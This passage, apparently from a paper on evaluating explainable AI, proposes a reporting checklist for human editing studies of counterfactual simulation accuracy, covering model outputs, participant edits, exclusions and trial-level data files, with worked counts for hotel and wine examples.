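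Recent proposals for AI evaluation in general cover part of what an editing study needs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a replication package with code, software settings and random seeds, or an explanation of how others can reproduce the work without one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about materials that are said to be available but aren't, and about studies of commercial models that don't report the version or settings. For explainable recommender systems, *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024) recommends preregistration and data sharing so that researchers can compare papers and combine their results.

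### A reporting list for editing studies

To let others recompute counterfactual simulation accuracy, researchers should publish:

- the model, or its output for every edit that participants could have made
- the cases, how the researchers chose them, and the explanation shown for each one, with the surrogate's output if there was a surrogate
- every edit that participants made, including failed attempts and edits that broke the rules
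- the exact instructions, along with the editing limits, practice, feedback and pay
- the number of people and trials excluded from each group, with the reason and the stage at which it happened
- a data file with one row per trial, giving an anonymous participant code, the group, the case, the trial's position, whether the explanation was visible, the final edit and the model's output, with skipped trials included

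The full set of model outputs is often small enough to publish. For 40 cases with six attributes and 100 slider positions each, there are at most 24,000 single-attribute edits. If participants can change all six attributes at once, there are a trillion possible combinations, so researchers have to publish the model itself.

Researchers can't list every possible edit to a text, but they can publish every version that participants tried, together with the model's output. In the hotel study, that would be about 39,000 texts (173 people with around 225 each). Saving the outputs matters most when a company runs the language model online, because the company may change or withdraw it. Researchers should also check free text for personal details before releasing it.

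With these files, a reader could calculate the chance rate under a different rule, find the ceiling, or see how much the exclusions changed the result. For the wine study, a reader could also score people's edits against the tree to see how often people followed it correctly and still failed.
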